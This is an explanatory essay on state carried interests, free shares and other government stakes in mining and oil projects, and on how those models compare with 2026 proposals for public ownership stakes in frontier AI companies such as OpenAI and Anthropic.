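# State carried interests in mining and petroleum as a model for public claims on frontier AI companies

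## What a state carried interest is

In most countries the state owns the oil and minerals in the ground, and private companies do much of the extracting. Governments tax those companies, and many also take shares in them, often without paying anything when they join. A state carried interest is one such share. The private partners pay the state's part of a project's costs at first and usually get the money back later, out of the profits that the state's share earns. (Managers of investment funds use the same phrase for their cut of a fund's profits, which is a different thing.)

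States have held stakes in mines and oil fields for more than half a century. Some of those stakes paid well, while others paid almost nothing. In 2026 US politicians and AI companies proposed that the public should likewise own part of the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Whether the states' experience is useful for designing a public stake in AI depends on what the states held, because "a 10 percent share" can come with very different terms.

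### Paid, carried and free stakes

If a state wants 10 percent of a mine that costs $1 billion to build, someone has to pay the state's $100 million share of the cost.

If the state puts up the money itself, it holds paid equity, which the oil industry calls a working interest. *State Participation in Oil, Gas and Mining* (2015), a briefing for parliaments by the non-profit Natural Resource Governance Institute (NRGI), says the state then pays a market rate for its shares and may have to meet cash calls, the operator's demands that each partner pay its part of the coming costs. For example, Botswana's mining act, quoted in the World Bank's *Toolkit for State Equity Participation in Mining Companies* (2022), a handbook for African lawmakers, lets the government take up to 15 percent of any new mine except a diamond mine and requires it to contribute to the costs in the same manner as the other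 shareholders. If the mine fails, the state loses its money, as the other shareholders do.

In a carried interest, the private partners provide the $100 million. The World Bank likens this to an interest-bearing loan from the project company, which the state repays from its future dividends. The state owns 10 percent from the start, but its budget may receive little or no cash until the debt is repaid. How long that takes depends on the size of the advance, the interest rate and the repayment schedule. The rate is typically higher than the partners' own cost of funds, according to *Cash Flow Analysis of Fiscal Regimes for Extractive Industries* (2024), an IMF working paper. A fast schedule takes all of the state's early income, while a slower one leaves some for the budget but adds more interest.

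A government may prefer a carried interest repaid from dividends to finding a large sum in a single year. Some investors prefer it too, since a partner that owes nothing during construction cannot delay the work by paying late. But if the project fails, there are no dividends to repay the investors from, and they bear the loss unless the state has guaranteed the loan. *The Taxation of Petroleum and Minerals* (Daniel et al., 2010) describes a petroleum regime based on Mozambique's. The partners carried the state's interest through exploration and could reclaim those costs with interest at one percentage point above Libor, then the standard rate for loans between banks.

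A state with a free carried interest never pays for its stake, either at the start or later. Tanzanian law defines a free carried interest as shares whose holder has all the rights of a shareholder and no obligation to contribute capital. The Tanzanian state must hold at least 16 percent of every company with a medium- or large-scale mining licence, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *The concept of free carried interest and state participation in Tanzania's mining* (2024). Ghana's 2006 act gives the state 10 percent on similar terms. But a state that takes such shares typically has to accept lower taxes or royalties in exchange, as NRGI points out.

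The terms are used loosely. Statutes often use "free carried" for interests that the state never has to repay. The World Bank separates the two forms in its glossary but later treats them as practically the same, with the private owners recouping their costs in both. The difference matters to a treasury, because in the example above one state owes $100 million plus interest and the other owes nothing. The repayment clause in a mining law or contract shows which form applies.

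### Royalties, profit taxes and production sharing

A state can take part of a mine's value without owning any of it. A royalty is a payment on output or sales, commonly a percentage of the minerals' value. The company owes it whether or not it makes a profit, so the state receives money as soon as the mine starts selling. Tax on profits comes later, because the company first deducts its costs and can usually carry the heavy losses of the construction years forward against later income, for up to five years in Ghana and ten in Sierra Leone. Dividends on the state's shares come later still. The company pays them from what remains after royalties, interest and tax, and only if it chooses to.

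Production sharing, which is common in oil, is a different arrangement in which the company pays all the costs and recovers them from part of the output, the "cost oil". Most contracts cap the cost oil, and the company carries any unrecovered costs into the next year. The company and the government divide the remaining output, the "profit oil", by a formula. The government's portion often rises with daily output, or with the ratio of the project's total revenue to its total costs to date. Because of the cap, the government gets some oil from the first day of production, even when the project is far from profitable.

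Countries with production sharing contracts collect most or all of their revenue as a share of physical output, whereas mining countries mostly rely on corporate income tax, according to IGF's *Designing and Implementing Production Sharing Contracts for the Mining Sector* (2022). IGF, the Intergovernmental Forum on Mining, Minerals, Metals and Sustainable Development, is a body of some 80 governments. A few mining countries have borrowed the idea. Gabon has added a 10 percent share of output to its mining terms since 2019, and its state mining company sells the minerals (Readhead, Tarus and colleagues, *The Future of Resource Taxation*, 2023).

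Governments often combine these tools. IGF cites an IMF model of a mining regime with a 5 percent royalty, a 30 percent profit tax and 10 percent free state equity. A government that wants only revenue can also take payments instead of shares. In 2003 Ghana agreed with the gold company Newmont to receive 10 percent of the net cash flow from its operations there instead of the usual 10 percent of free shares. The agreement specified which costs counted, which made the income fairly predictable. In the same agreement, the state gave up its right to acquire any other interest until 15 years after production began.

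### Who holds the stake, and what comes with it

Unlike a tax, shares carry rights that somebody has to exercise. In some countries a ministry or treasury officer holds the shares. Tanzania's, for instance, belong to its Treasury Registrar. Other countries use a state-owned company. Guinea set one up to manage its mining shares and required it to pass the dividends on to the state. A fund can also hold the shares. Under Eswatini's 2011 mining law, the government takes 25 percent of large mines without payment, keeps 15 percentage points in a fund meant to give citizens investment opportunities, and sets aside the other 10 for citizens to buy at market value. The World Bank advises governments to use a separate company with a commercial mandate and no regulatory role. NRGI warns that such a company can become a "state within a state" if parliament does not watch it.

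The holder's powers vary a good deal from law to law. The table draws on the World Bank's collection of laws and, for Tanzania, on Clyde & Co.

| Law | State's share | Cost to the state | Rights and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana, 1999 | Up to 15%, at its option | Same contributions as other shareholders | Up to two directors |
| Cameroon, 2016 | 10%, and more by agreement | First 10% free | No dilution; preference when another shareholder sells |
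| Kenya, 2016 | 10% of large or strategic projects | Free | Votes; directors in proportion to its shares; no part in daily management; no dilution |
| Chad, 2018 | 12.5%, plus up to 15% by agreement | First 12.5% free | No dilution; the state may not sell or pledge the free shares |
| Tanzania, 2022 | At least 16%, up to 50% in return for tax breaks | Free | Votes; company reports; two of five directors; no dilution |

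Dilution reduces an owner's percentage of a company when the company issues new shares to others. If a company with 100 shares issues 100 more, a holder of 10 goes from 10 percent to 5. Many African mining laws forbid diluting the state's free shares. Under Benin's code, the state keeps its 10 percent through every capital increase without paying, so the private owners finance the state's part as well as their own. A right of first refusal applies to existing shares and lets its holder match an outsider's offer before another shareholder sells.

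Tanzania's rules also address shareholder loans, which a parent company makes to its own mine and recovers with interest before anyone receives a dividend. When such a loan bears interest, the government is in principle entitled to loan notes in proportion to its free shares, so that it collects part of the interest. The rules exempt loans at a "reasonable interest rate" that favours the venture, but the legislation does not define that phrase.

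A seat on the board gives the state limited power. Directors owe a duty to the company and all its shareholders, so a government-appointed director cannot simply act for the government, which also regulates the company. The World Bank thinks a state with a minority stake probably cannot make a mining company pursue aims such as local jobs, and advises writing those aims into the mining law or the contract. A state can ask for a "golden share", which lets it veto certain decisions, but these shares have become less common and can put investors off.

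A carry ends when the state has repaid it, but the shares normally last until the mine closes or somebody sells. The World Bank judges that dividends during a mine's life are usually minor, and that the best chance of a large payment comes when the owners sell the company or its assets. The toolkit therefore recommends a tag-along right, which lets a small shareholder sell when a large one does. Kenya may sell its free shares if it first offers them to the licence holder. Chad is not allowed to sell its shares, which keeps them in public hands but also lowers their value. Some governments have looked for ways to turn their stakes into cash, but it is unclear whether any has succeeded.

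### From nationalisation to minority shares

Many of these arrangements go back to the end of colonial rule. From the late 1960s, newly independent African states, notably Zambia, set up national mining companies, partly for the revenue and partly because owning the minerals symbolised sovereignty. In Latin America, Chile and Venezuela took control of their mines out of nationalism, resentment of US dominance and sympathy for socialism. In the 1970s, a wave of nationalisations in OPEC countries moved control of oil from private to state companies.

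By the 1980s and early 1990s, governments had lost faith in state mining. The companies had performed badly, and the break-up of the Soviet Union discredited central planning. Prices also contributed. Metals became cheaper almost continuously for 30 years while oil became more expensive, which left state oil companies better able to absorb their inefficiency, according to IGF's *Increasing Fiscal Benefits Through Commercial State-Owned Enterprises in the Mining Sector* (2022). Governments accepted smaller shares and sought private investors, though very few reversed a nationalisation outright.

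Interest in state participation returned when mineral prices began to rise in 2003 and 2004. Namibia founded a state mining company, Epangelo. Tanzania passed a law in 2017 giving the state free shares, and the Democratic Republic of Congo adopted a code in 2018 that gives the state 10 percent free and another 5 percent when a licence is renewed. Commentators tend to call these measures "resource nationalism". Mining Indaba, an industry conference, finds the label unhelpful because it lumps together minority shares in private mines, national mining companies and state control of the trade in particular minerals.

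### What governments expect from a stake

Advocates claim three benefits, which NRGI lists as direct revenue, better monitoring and the building of skills. Its own evidence on each is mixed.

The private partner often controls the accounts used to calculate dividends, and payments may start years after the mine does. The Congolese state company Gécamines complained that only one mining company had paid it any dividend between 2001 and 2017, though the country's mines had produced 3.5 million tons of copper in that time. It blamed costs that always exceeded the forecasts in the feasibility studies.

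The case for using a state's stake to monitor a company is strongest where the tax office is weak. A shareholder with a board seat sees documents that an outside inspector may never get. These include evidence of transfer pricing, the prices that companies under one owner charge each other, which they can use to move profit abroad. Trinidad and Tobago has used its equity to strengthen enforcement. But NRGI found that many government shareholders elsewhere are shut out of major decisions and have little more authority than the regulator already had.

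Brazil's Petrobras and Malaysia's Petronas grew into capable oil companies, but many other state companies did not. The World Bank notes that governments often appoint ordinary officials to the boards of mining companies, and that these officials learn little unless they have the technical background to follow the discussion.

The World Bank observes that none of the places mining companies rated most attractive in a 2021 survey by the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank, requires state equity. This is weak evidence that state stakes drive investors away, because the survey measures companies' preferences, and companies would naturally rather not share ownership.

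Norway, Nigeria, Botswana and Chile have the longest and best-known histories of state ownership in mining and petroleum, but the term "carried interest" fits only Norway and Nigeria, each in part. Norway used a true carry until 1992, when the other companies in a licence stopped paying the exploration costs of Statoil, the state oil company (Lund 2014, *State participation and taxation in Norwegian petroleum*). The Norwegian state pays its share of the costs on the direct stake it has held since 1984. Nigeria's state oil company owes its share of the costs in its joint ventures with foreign firms, so those stakes are paid equity, and its partners advanced its share only in some financing deals. Botswana and De Beers each own half of the diamond company Debswana. Diamonds fall outside Botswana's 15 percent option, and the government negotiates its share in them case by case. Chile owns all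 of its copper company, Codelco, so there is no partner to carry the state's share.

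## Proposals for a public stake in AI companies, and the stakes Washington already holds

Like a mining law that gives the state 10 percent of every mine, a proposal for a public stake in AI companies has to settle who pays for the shares, who votes them and who receives the dividends. Most proposals so far leave at least one of these questions open.

In 2019 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute made an early proposal that involved no shares. Under their "Windfall Clause", an AI company would make a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became extremely large relative to world economic output. In their illustration, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, then gives away 1 percent of any profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and half of everything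 above that. World output is now more than $100 trillion a year, so a company would pay nothing until its annual profits passed $100 billion, and the 20 percent rate would start above $1 trillion.

Such a promise costs a company little when it signs, because it will probably never have to pay much. O'Keefe and colleagues expected it to win the company goodwill from employees, governments and the public. The money would go to humanity at large rather than to one treasury, and nobody outside the company would gain a vote. The clause works like a steeply progressive profit tax that companies accept in advance. Its weakness, as with any profit tax, is that the amount due depends on the company's own accounts. A company that spends its income on training the next model reports little profit, however valuable it becomes. A shareholder would still own part of that value, and the main proposals of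 2026 involve shares.

### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) on 18 June 2026. Its findings treat AI as a public resource on the ground that its value comes from books, code, art and conversations that many generations produced. They cite Alaska, which built a fund from its oil revenues and pays residents a yearly dividend ($3,284 each in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025). Sanders, however, wants shares in the AI companies themselves.

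The bill would create a stock tax, paid in a company's own shares. Each covered company would have to issue enough new shares to give the Treasury 50 percent of every class. This would double the number of shares and halve every existing owner's percentage. The company would lose no cash and the government would pay nothing, so existing shareholders would bear the whole cost.

Sanders's office calls this a one-time tax, but the text also requires a company that issues more shares, including shares for its employees, to issue the same number again to the government. Suppose a company is worth $800 billion after paying the tax, split equally between the fund and private owners. It then raises $100 billion from new investors and is worth $900 billion. The new investors own $100 billion of that and the fund still owns half, now $450 billion, which leaves the earlier private owners with $350 billion,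 down from $400 billion. They have in effect paid the fund's $50 billion share of the new capital. Many African mining laws contain the same rule against dilution, but the government's share here is several times larger.

The tax would reach well beyond the developers of frontier models. It would cover any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models whose training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Chip makers would be included because the definition covers semiconductors for AI data centres. This breadth helps explain the fund's projected size. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Sanders's office, 2026) put it at $7 trillion at current valuations. Half of OpenAI, at its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, would contribute only $426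 billion.

Many of the companies covered also have other businesses, and the bill would give them 90 days to separate their AI business completely. After that, the AI company could not run, finance or share directors with a business of any other kind, and no company with other business could own it. For a group like Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, 90 days is very little time for a break-up. The tax would be due at the end of the 90 days even if the split was incomplete. A company that underpaid would owe up to 60 percent in shares instead of 50, and other clauses would stop companies from escaping by moving their legal home abroad.

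Seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would appoint them with the Senate's consent, but only from lists of candidates. The Senate majority leader would draw up the lists for four seats, including the chair, and the Speaker of the House would do so for the other three. One seat is for a representative of labour, one for a manager of pension or similar funds, and others for people with experience in AI, privacy and security. Sanders's office describes the lists as bipartisan. The text requires the two leaders to consult senior committee members of both parties on every seat except the chair and vice-chair, and caps any one party at four commissioners. Commissioners would serve five years. They could not hold shares in the companies, or work for any of them in the five years after leaving office. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

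The commission would vote the shares and elect as many directors as the votes allow. With exactly half the votes, it could block anything that needs a majority but could not pass a motion without another shareholder's support. Its directors would have to advance worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even against the company's financial interests, whereas a government's directors in a mining company must normally act in the company's interests. No shareholder could sue the commission's directors for carrying out these duties. The commission would publish its votes every quarter. It could not use its votes to coordinate competing companies, although it would own half of each.

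Sanders's office expects a 5 percent annual dividend to provide more than $1,000 for everyone in America, which matches its estimate of the fund's size ($350 billion a year among some 340 million people). The bill authorises Congress to appropriate 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year, minus running costs, for direct payments and for needs such as health care, education and housing. It does not guarantee the $1,000, because Congress could appropriate less or spend all of the money on services. Payments may not force the fund to sell shares, and the bill does not specify where the cash would come from if the companies reinvest their earnings and pay no dividends.

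Sanders's office adds that if the companies lose value, they will bear the losses and the federal government will not. This is right in that the government would have put no money in, but the fund's shares would lose value along with everyone else's, and the payments that depend on them would fall too.

Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The Senate sent it to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and in August the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026) listed no later action. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends at the start of January 2027 unless it has become law by then. If it or a successor passed, companies or their shareholders might challenge its constitutionality, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a briefing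 for members of Congress.

### OpenAI's fund and its reported offer of 5 percent

OpenAI proposed its own fund two months before Sanders did. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which the company calls "early and exploratory", includes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would invest in AI companies and the many other firms that use AI, and it could pay its returns directly to citizens. It would depend less on the fortunes of a few AI companies than Sanders's fund would, but it would give the public much less say in how those companies behave. The passage on the fund, quoted at length in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, does not cover votes or managers. Policymakers and AI companies would work out together where the first money would come from.

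Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made a more specific proposal elsewhere, which Gardels quotes. Companies above a certain valuation would pay, in shares, an annual tax of 2.5 percent of their market value. Each payment would be small, but if the fund never sold its shares, it would own about 22 percent of a company after ten years, more than the 16 percent of a mine that Tanzania requires at the outset.

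In early July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the US government 5 percent of the company. The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at the March valuation, and the government would pay no cash and hold it through a new public wealth vehicle, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Altman was suggesting that the leading AI companies each give 5 percent, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026), which cites the same report. The talks were at an early stage, though OpenAI had first approached the White House more than a year before, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026).

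Half of OpenAI would be worth ten times the reported offer of 5 percent. If the public received 5 percent of the smaller stake's value each year, as Sanders proposes for his fund, each person would get about $6 a year. Stakes of 5 percent in several companies would raise that figure, but the payments would still be far smaller than a basic income.

President Donald Trump welcomed the idea in June. SiliconANGLE quotes him telling reporters that such an arrangement "could be a beautiful thing", and *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reports that he was interested in a stake as a way for the American people to profit from AI. Trump planned to discuss it with the companies, but *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) notes that no legal mechanism existed for giving citizens such equity.

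Reports of the offer omit much of what a mining law would specify, including whether the shares would carry votes, who would run the vehicle, whether citizens would receive payments, and what would happen to the 5 percent when OpenAI next sold shares. If OpenAI sold $100 billion of new shares at the March valuation, a 5 percent stake without protection against dilution would shrink to about 4.5 percent. The stake would still be worth $42.6 billion, because the company would have the new cash, but the public would own less of whatever the company earned later. The Congressional Research Service reported in a 28 August briefing that the White House had released no details as of July.

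### Anthropic's position

Sanders's bill cites OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as industry leaders who support an AI sovereign wealth fund, which overstates Anthropic's support. The bill quotes Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), which lists nine groups of policy ideas, most of them from outside economists and advisers. National funds with stakes in AI appear among the measures for a future of dramatic job losses and worsening inequality. Anthropic stated that the ideas did not necessarily represent its own positions.

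Anthropic went somewhat further in June 2026, in an economic framework published with *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The framework recommends different measures for unemployment at about 5 percent, at 10 percent, and at unprecedented levels. It includes sovereign wealth models and equity sharing only in the last case, alongside basic income and new taxes, and the company says it is "less certain about the right answers here". Fortune (2026) noted that the US unemployment rate was then 4.3 percent, so a public fund is a contingency plan under this framework.

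The framework's measures for 5 percent unemployment include a smaller step towards public ownership. The United States already has publicly supported investment accounts that can hold only index funds, which are baskets of many companies' shares. Anthropic proposes opening these accounts to more people and allowing a wider range of investments. It notes that the accounts cannot now hold a stake in AI companies specifically. Citizens would own the shares themselves, and no state body would vote the shares.

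In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, much of the workforce will need long-term income support. He suggests paying for it with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains, and mentions universal capital accounts as another route. He does not propose that the state own part of an AI company. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that in early July, after the news of OpenAI's offer, Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake in the company.

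### What the US government already owns

While these proposals circulated, the Trump administration already held shares in companies in other industries. The Congressional Research Service lists critical minerals, semiconductors and quantum computing among the sectors where federal agencies have made deals involving equity, loans, shared revenue or voting rights, often for national security reasons. Stan mentions holdings in Intel and IBM. The terms vary, as four of the deals show.

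The largest of the four is in the chip maker Intel, which agreed in August 2025 to issue the government 433.3 million new shares, 9.9 percent of the company, at $20.47 each. Washington had already promised Intel the $8.9 billion it used to buy them. Of this, $5.7 billion was unpaid grants under the 2022 CHIPS Act, and $3.2 billion came from a programme to make secure chips for the military. According to Intel's announcement, the government also dropped the profit-sharing and repayment terms on $2.2 billion in grants it had paid earlier, and so gave up a conditional claim on Intel's profits.

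The government has no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received a warrant to buy another 5 percent at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip manufacturing business. Intel's shares traded above $24 on the day of the deal and near $37 at the end of 2025, when the government's stake was worth about $16 billion. Each $1 change in the share price changes the value of the stake by $433 million. The agreement gives the government little formal power over Intel, but a president can put pressure on the company without owning shares. Two weeks before the deal, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign, and he dropped the demand after the two met.

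When Nippon Steel of Japan bought US Steel in June 2025, the US government received a golden share in return for approving the takeover. The share carries no dividend or other claim on profits, but it lets the president appoint one director and veto a move of the headquarters from Pittsburgh, a change of name, cuts to promised investment, the transfer of jobs abroad and some plant closures. Within three months, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that Trump would use the golden share to prevent it, The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025. This intervention to protect local jobs is the clearest case so far of Washington acting as an owner.

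The other two deals concern mines. In July 2025 the Pentagon paid $400 million for preferred shares in MP Materials, which mines rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets, at Mountain Pass in California. Preferred shares usually rank ahead of ordinary ones for payment. The Pentagon can convert its shares into ordinary ones, which together with a warrant could give it about 15 percent of the company and make it the largest shareholder. It also took on much of the commercial risk by guaranteeing MP a minimum price for its main product for ten years, well above the market price at the time.

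The Energy Department's stake in Thacker Pass, a lithium mine under construction in Nevada, comes closest to the free shares a state receives under an African mining code. The department had agreed to lend the project $2.26 billion. In the autumn of 2025 it eased the repayment schedule and in return received warrants, at almost no cost, for 5 percent of the developer, Lithium Americas, and another 5 percent of the joint venture that owns the mine. As a shareholder, the government pays none of the construction costs, though as the lender it would lose heavily if the mine failed.

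### How the terms compare with a carried interest

The table sets these arrangements beside Kenya's free share in large mines.

| Arrangement | Public share | What the public gives | Later costs | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya's mining law | 10% | Mineral rights | Private owners bear them; no dilution | Votes; directors in proportion |
| S. 4825 | 50% | Nothing | Private owners bear them; no dilution | Votes; directors with a public mandate |
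| OpenAI's reported offer | 5% | No cash | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Intel | 9.9% | $8.9 billion in promised grants | No duty to contribute; new issues shrink the share | No board seat; votes with the board |
| US Steel | One golden share | Approval of a takeover | None | Vetoes; one director |
| Thacker Pass | 5% of the developer and 5% of the venture | Easier loan terms | No duty to contribute as a shareholder | Warrants for shares |

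None of these is a true carried interest. The Sanders bill would give the fund a free carried interest, because nobody could reclaim anything from it, and the fund's half would be far larger than the 10 to 16 percent that is usual in the African laws. The rule against dilution would also cost the other owners more than it does in mining. A mine needs most of its capital once, before it opens, while an AI company raises money repeatedly and pays many of its employees partly in shares. Each time it issued new shares, the earlier private owners would absorb the dilution that would otherwise fall on the fund's half.

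The state's contribution also differs. A state receives free shares in a mine in return for access to its minerals. The Sanders bill tries to supply an equivalent by declaring AI a public resource, because the models learned from the public's work. That may be a fair argument for compensation, but the state does not own that work as it owns an ore body, and it has no licence to withhold if a company refuses the terms. Washington could bargain with grants for Intel and a loan for Thacker Pass, but it has less to offer OpenAI, which raised its money privately.

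Governments elsewhere have more often bought into AI companies early. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United Kingdom launched a £500 million fund for domestic AI start-ups in 2026, and that China's government has invested through venture funds for over a decade, often gaining a say in company decisions. It cites a study which found that 71 percent of Chinese AI firms with both state and private venture capital had received the state's money first. These governments paid for their shares and took the risk that the start-ups would fail.

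The Sanders bill would apply much later in a company's life than Kenya's rule does. A mining company that applies for a licence in Kenya knows about the state's 10 percent before it spends anything, and can adjust its plans or go elsewhere. Investors in OpenAI had no such warning when they invested. The tax would work more like Kenya's rule for companies founded after the bill became law, because their founders would know that half of the shares were due once AI sales passed $200 million a year.

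## How a carried interest divides costs, profits and risk

A company deciding whether to drill for oil weighs what it would earn from a discovery against what it would lose on a dry hole. A state's stake reduces the earnings, but it reduces the loss only if the state pays part of the drilling cost. A small oil prospect with invented numbers shows how much this can affect the company's decision.

Exploration costs $20 million. If the company finds oil, it spends another $80 million on development and sells the oil for $240 million, which leaves a profit of $140 million. If it finds nothing, it loses the $20 million. At a 1 in 4 chance of success, a company that drilled many such prospects would gain $20 million on each, on average. (All further amounts in the example are in millions of dollars. It leaves out other taxes and the interest that money earns over time.)

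Suppose a state takes a 20 percent share in an oil project that costs 20 to explore and 80 to develop, and that earns 240 in sales. With paid equity, the state pays 4 of the exploration cost and 16 of the development cost, and receives 48 of the sales. With an exploration carry that it never repays, it pays nothing until the company finds oil, then pays its 16 and receives its 48. Countries often have a right to join a project once studies have shown that it is viable, according to the IMF's *Cash Flow Analysis of Fiscal Regimes for Extractive Industries*, and private investors then bear all the exploration risk. With a free share, the state pays nothing and receives 20 percent of the profit after all costs.

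| Terms | Company, if it finds oil | Company, if it does not | Company's average at 1 in 4 | Company's average at 1 in 7 | State's average at 1 in 4 | State's average at 1 in 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No state share | 140 | −20 | 20 | 2.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Paid equity | 112 | −16 | 16 | 2.3 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Exploration carry, never repaid | 108 | −20 | 12 | −1.7 | 8 | 4.6 |
| Free share of profit | 112 | −20 | 13 | −1.1 | 7 | 4.0 |

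If the chance of success is 1 in 4, the company drills on any of these terms. At 1 in 7, the prospect is still worth 2.9, and the company drills under paid equity. Under the exploration carry or the free share, it expects a loss and does not drill, so the state does not collect the 4 or more shown in the table.

The cost of the dry holes explains the difference. At a success rate of 1 in 7, each discovery has to make up for six failures, which cost 120 in all. That leaves a surplus of only 20 from the 140 earned on a discovery, and a company that had to give up more than 20 would lose money by drilling. The free share takes 28 and the exploration carry takes 32. Paid equity also takes 28, but the state has paid 4 towards each of the six dry holes, 24 in all, so its net claim is 4 of the 20.

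A treasury that looks only at producing fields may overestimate how much of the 140 it can safely take. *Theoretical Perspectives on Resource Tax Design* (Boadway and Keen, 2009) gives the example of a search that costs $10 million and has a 1 in 10 chance of finding a deposit worth $160 million. A successful company makes a profit of $150 million, but a tax of more than $60 million on that profit would make the search lose money on average.

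### Why a paid stake is neutral

A tax or stake is neutral if companies make the same decisions with it as they would without it. Lund, an economist at the University of Oslo, says the basic condition is symmetry, meaning that the state bears the same percentage of every cost as it takes of every income. Paid equity meets this condition. A paid stake of 20 percent reduces the company's share of every cost and income by a fifth, so its profit or loss also shrinks by a fifth, but a gain never becomes a loss. The company in the example drills if the chance of success is better than 1 in 8, whether the state's paid stake is 20 percent, 90 percent or nothing. A free 20 percent share raises the threshold to about 1 in 6.6, and the exploration carry raises it to 1 in 6.4.

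The economist E. Cary Brown described a tax with the same effect in 1948. The treasury takes a fixed percentage of a company's cash flow, the money coming in minus the money going out. In years when cash flow is negative, the treasury pays the company the same percentage of the shortfall. At 20 percent, it would pay the company 4 for exploration and 16 for development, and collect 48 when the oil sold. A state with a 20 percent paid stake would pay and receive the same amounts in the same years.

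Lund therefore treats the Norwegian state's direct stake in its oil fields as a form of taxation. The stake differs from a tax in giving the state a partner's votes and access to documents, and in how it affects the tax that a foreign company owes at home. The home country may give the company credit for a foreign tax but not for a foreign state's share of the field. US oil companies pay no US tax on their Norwegian income because the United States gives them credit for Norwegian taxes. Lund points out that they would owe US tax if Norway relied on its stake alone.

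According to the IMF paper, free equity is the most regressive form of state participation, meaning that it takes proportionally more from weaker projects. In the example, the free share takes 35 percent of the average value of the 1 in 4 prospect (7 of 20) and 140 percent of the value of the 1 in 7 prospect (4 of 2.9). Paid equity takes 20 percent of each.

### What changes when the state repays the carry

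In most carried interests the state repays its partners, but repayment alone does not make the stake neutral. Suppose the company advances the state's entire cost share of 20 and, after a discovery, recovers it without interest from the state's 48. The state then keeps 28. If the hole is dry, the company loses the 20, as it would with the free share.

Interest can correct this if the rate is high enough to cover the failures as well as the delay. The company advances 4 for the state's share of exploration and recovers the money only if it finds oil. To break even on average, it has to get back 16 if the chance of finding oil is 1 in 4, and 28 if the chance is 1 in 7, so a single contractual interest rate cannot suit both prospects. The Mozambique-based regime set interest at one percentage point above Libor, which compensated companies for the delay but hardly at all for the risk of finding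 nothing.

Ross Garnaut and Anthony Clunies Ross proposed the resource rent tax in 1975. Under this tax, a company's early losses grow with interest until later income has covered them, and the treasury takes a percentage of what is left. Boadway and Keen explain that a carried interest repaid with interest works in the same way, with the state's share as the tax rate. Under either arrangement, a company that never finds oil has no later income from that project to set its losses against.

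A treasury can close the gap by promising to refund its percentage of the losses when a project fails. Stephen Bond and Michael Devereux showed in the 1990s that if the company is certain of the refund, the losses it carries forward need to grow only at the interest rate on a safe loan, and the same rate works for every prospect. The promise costs the treasury as much as paying its share at the start would, though it pays later, and the promise works only if companies believe it.

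Without a refund, the state holds something like a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price if the share turns out to be worth more. An option is worth more on a riskier asset, so a claim only on successes takes more from risky projects than from equally valuable safe ones. A project that costs 100 and is certain to earn 120 is worth 20, the same as the 1 in 4 prospect, but the free share takes 4 from the safe project and an average of 7 from the prospect.

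### The risk that moves to the treasury

The state takes on risk in exchange for neutrality. If a government licenses at once ten of the prospects that have a 1 in 4 chance of success, and takes paid stakes of 20 percent, it spends 40 on exploration before it knows whether there is any oil. On average it makes a profit of 40, but there is about a 1 in 18 chance that all ten wells are dry and about a 1 in 4 chance that it loses money overall.

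Free shares in the same ten prospects would earn 70 on average and could never cost the treasury anything. To earn as much from paid stakes, the state would need 35 percent of each prospect and would have to raise 70 before the first discovery. Companies would be no worse off with these paid stakes than with the free shares, and they would still drill the prospects with a 1 in 7 chance of success. Many governments cannot raise that money, or would have to borrow it at high interest.

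Boadway and Keen argue that a project's risk should fall mainly on whichever side can bear it more easily. An international oil company can offset a dry hole in one country with a discovery in another, while a poor country with three or four prospects cannot. Such a country may do well to accept a free or carried share, even if that means losing some marginal prospects. Norway moved to a neutral system only as it grew richer and learned more about its oil.

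Lund suggests slower licensing as a partial solution. A government that licenses two prospects a year instead of ten at once pays 8 for its 20 percent of the exploration, and it can learn something about the later prospects from the early wells. The drawback is that its income also arrives later. The government could also start with a small paid stake and take larger ones in new licences as the uncertainty falls.

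### How a royalty compares

In the example, a royalty of 11.7 percent of sales would raise 28 from a discovery and nothing from a dry hole, the same as the free share, so the company would refuse the same 1 in 7 prospect. The two differ when a discovery disappoints. Suppose the oil sells for 88 instead of 240. The company has already spent 20 on exploration, and it will develop the field if the sales revenue it keeps exceeds the development cost of 80. With the free share it goes ahead, because there is no profit to share and development reduces its loss from 20 to 12. The royalty would take 10 of the 88 and leave 78, less than the cost of development, so the company would leave the oil in the ground and the state would get nothing.

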